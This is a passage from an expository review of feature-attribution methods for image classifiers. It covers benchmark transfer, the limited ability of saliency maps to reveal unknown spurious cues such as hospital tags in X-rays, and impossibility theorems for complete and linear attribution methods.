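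Another comparison is possible because Hesse and colleagues ran single-deletion tests on both cartoon birds and ImageNet photographs, and both tests included a ResNet-50. The table shows the bird scores converted to average rank correlations, so both columns use the same scale. The photograph scores come from the network with extra training on missing patches.

| Method | Cartoon birds | Photographs |
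|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Three of the four methods have nearly the same score in both tests, while Grad-CAM moves from third place to first. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.4, but this means little with only four methods, and the lowest three scores for birds are too close to rank reliably. Grad-CAM plausibly rises because its coarse map can more easily pick out a square patch covering a sixteenth of the photograph than a bird's eye or beak. If so, the size and shape of the features matter more here than whether they are artificial. Hesse and colleagues' check with more realistic birds, which hardly changed their results, is consistent with this.

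### When the user doesn't know what to look for

A benchmark scores an attribution map on the region that the experimenter manipulated, but someone examining an ordinary network may not suspect that region. Adebayo, Muelly and two colleagues studied this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and made one class recognisable by a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

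To measure each network's reliance on the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the marked class and measured the share that it then moved into that class. A network counted as relying on the cue if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every cue and class. This is a stronger check than accuracy alone because it shows whether adding the cue changes the network's answer.

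The researchers then compared the maps to a mask of the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. The table gives the results for images that contain the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
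| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods score similarly on networks that rely on the tag and on normal networks, so a map's resemblance to the tag doesn't show that the network relies on it. Guided Backpropagation scores best on the networks that rely on the tag. For dogs, the gradient map resembles the tag slightly more when the network ignores it. The measure is imperfect because the mask is mostly empty, and a map can resemble it by being dark in the same places. Even so, these maps would not help a user decide which network to trust.

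Guided Backpropagation also scores highest for the normal networks, on hands, knees and dogs alike. This fits its failure in the weight-randomisation test and its persistent dog outlines in BAM. The specific failure that carried over from those tests was a tendency to highlight visible edges that the network doesn't need. The method still scored highest when the network did rely on the tag. A failure in one of these tests is therefore more useful for predicting similar failures than for judging the method in general.

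The researchers next considered a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. They compared the two networks' maps on such images. For hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the user. These results don't fully support their reasoning, because by their own rule of thumb a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so most of the maps did change. A better argument is that a user with only one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and that a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. It would also help to know how similar the maps of two normal networks are, because separate training runs might produce differences just as large.

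Reliance on the blurred background was even harder to show. All the methods had trouble with it even when the researchers knew where to look, much as Zhou and colleagues' methods did with artefacts that are hard to see.

In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible spurious cues. For the classifier that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, with or without the warning. With TCAV it was 3 without the warning and 2 with it. Adebayo and colleagues count only the group that had both TCAV and the warning as having rejected the classifier. The drop from 4 to 3 suggests that explanations raised some doubts even without the warning, but a rating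 of 3 would not be enough to stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious cues. It also compares explanations from networks with and without the cue. This comparison can show that explanations contain information about the cue, but a user with a single suspect network has no clean network to compare it with.

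### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the plain gradient isn't complete.

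With a single feature, the argument takes only a few lines. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be $x=2$, and consider two models:

$$f_A(x)=\max(0,\,x-1),\qquad f_B(x)=\min(x,\,3-x).$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x=2$, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in each case. But if $x$ rises slightly above 2, the first model's output rises and the second's falls. The user is asking only about what happens near 2, but the score depends on the outputs at both 0 and 2.

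Linearity extends the construction to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. They assume that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this second condition unless they are very small. Linear models don't, and their scores are reliable.

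Suppose that an auditor wants to know from the score whether raising a feature would raise the output. If a rule answers "yes" for a score of 1 with probability $q$, it is right about $f_A$ with probability $q$ and about $f_B$ with probability $1-q$. The theorem puts this as

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where each term is the probability of a correct answer in the worst case, one for models of the first kind and one for models of the second. Tossing a coin does equally well. The gradient avoids the problem for changes that are small enough, since it looks only at the neighbourhood of the input.

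A worst-case result doesn't show how often such models occur in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and state that at $x=1$ the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. The printed condition on the baseline seems incomplete because it requires only that the average of $x^n$ over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1. If $n=2$ and the baseline is always 0.8, the condition holds, but the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. The stated range is correct if the average baseline value is also zero.

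Their experiments on trained networks are more relevant to transfer. For each of eight standard tabular and image datasets, they trained ten networks, chose 20 test examples, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Running the network on these altered inputs showed directly whether raising the feature raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions of these results based on Integrated Gradients or SHAP were close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but all five methods were about as good as guessing on images.

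This test checked attribution methods against measured facts about naturally trained networks, and the methods did badly. But for images, each feature was a single pixel. Few people want to know what happens if one pixel becomes slightly brighter, and the effect may be too small for its direction to matter much. A method could fail this test and still correctly show which region of the photograph the network depends on.

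The theorem also helps explain how a method can pass a benchmark and then fail elsewhere. A benchmark contains only a few kinds of model, such as networks that need the dog and networks that don't. Within that set, a high score may reliably indicate that the dog matters. A naturally trained network could give the same score for a different reason, as $f_B$ does in the example. Applying the benchmark result to a naturally trained network therefore requires the extra assumption that the two kinds of network behave similarly between the baseline and the image.

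For a benchmark result to carry over, the attribution map must also be used to answer the same question. BAM and FunnyBirds test the effect of removing an object, while the theorem concerns smaller changes near the input. With a single feature, completeness guarantees that Integrated Gradients gives exactly the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline value. A good result on removal is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it is no reason to trust what the same map implies about a slight change.

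Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then answer it by running the model many times with the feature changed. The better benchmarks establish their ground truth the same way. This method works on a naturally trained network if the user already suspects a feature and can change it realistically, as with a hospital tag. It is much harder to apply to the texture of a lung, and it can't be used for a cue that nobody has thought of.

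*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no attribution method can rank strongly correlated features in a way that is faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, and one training run produces a network that relies more on the first, while another produces a network that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must differ between the two networks, so it is not stable. Leaving the two features unranked avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete.

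Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark by making every cue except the planted one unreliable. Natural data usually contain many overlapping cues, such as a bird's colour, its shape and the water behind it. A developer who retrains a network on such data should therefore check the network's attribution maps again, even if the attribution method, dataset and accuracy are unchanged.
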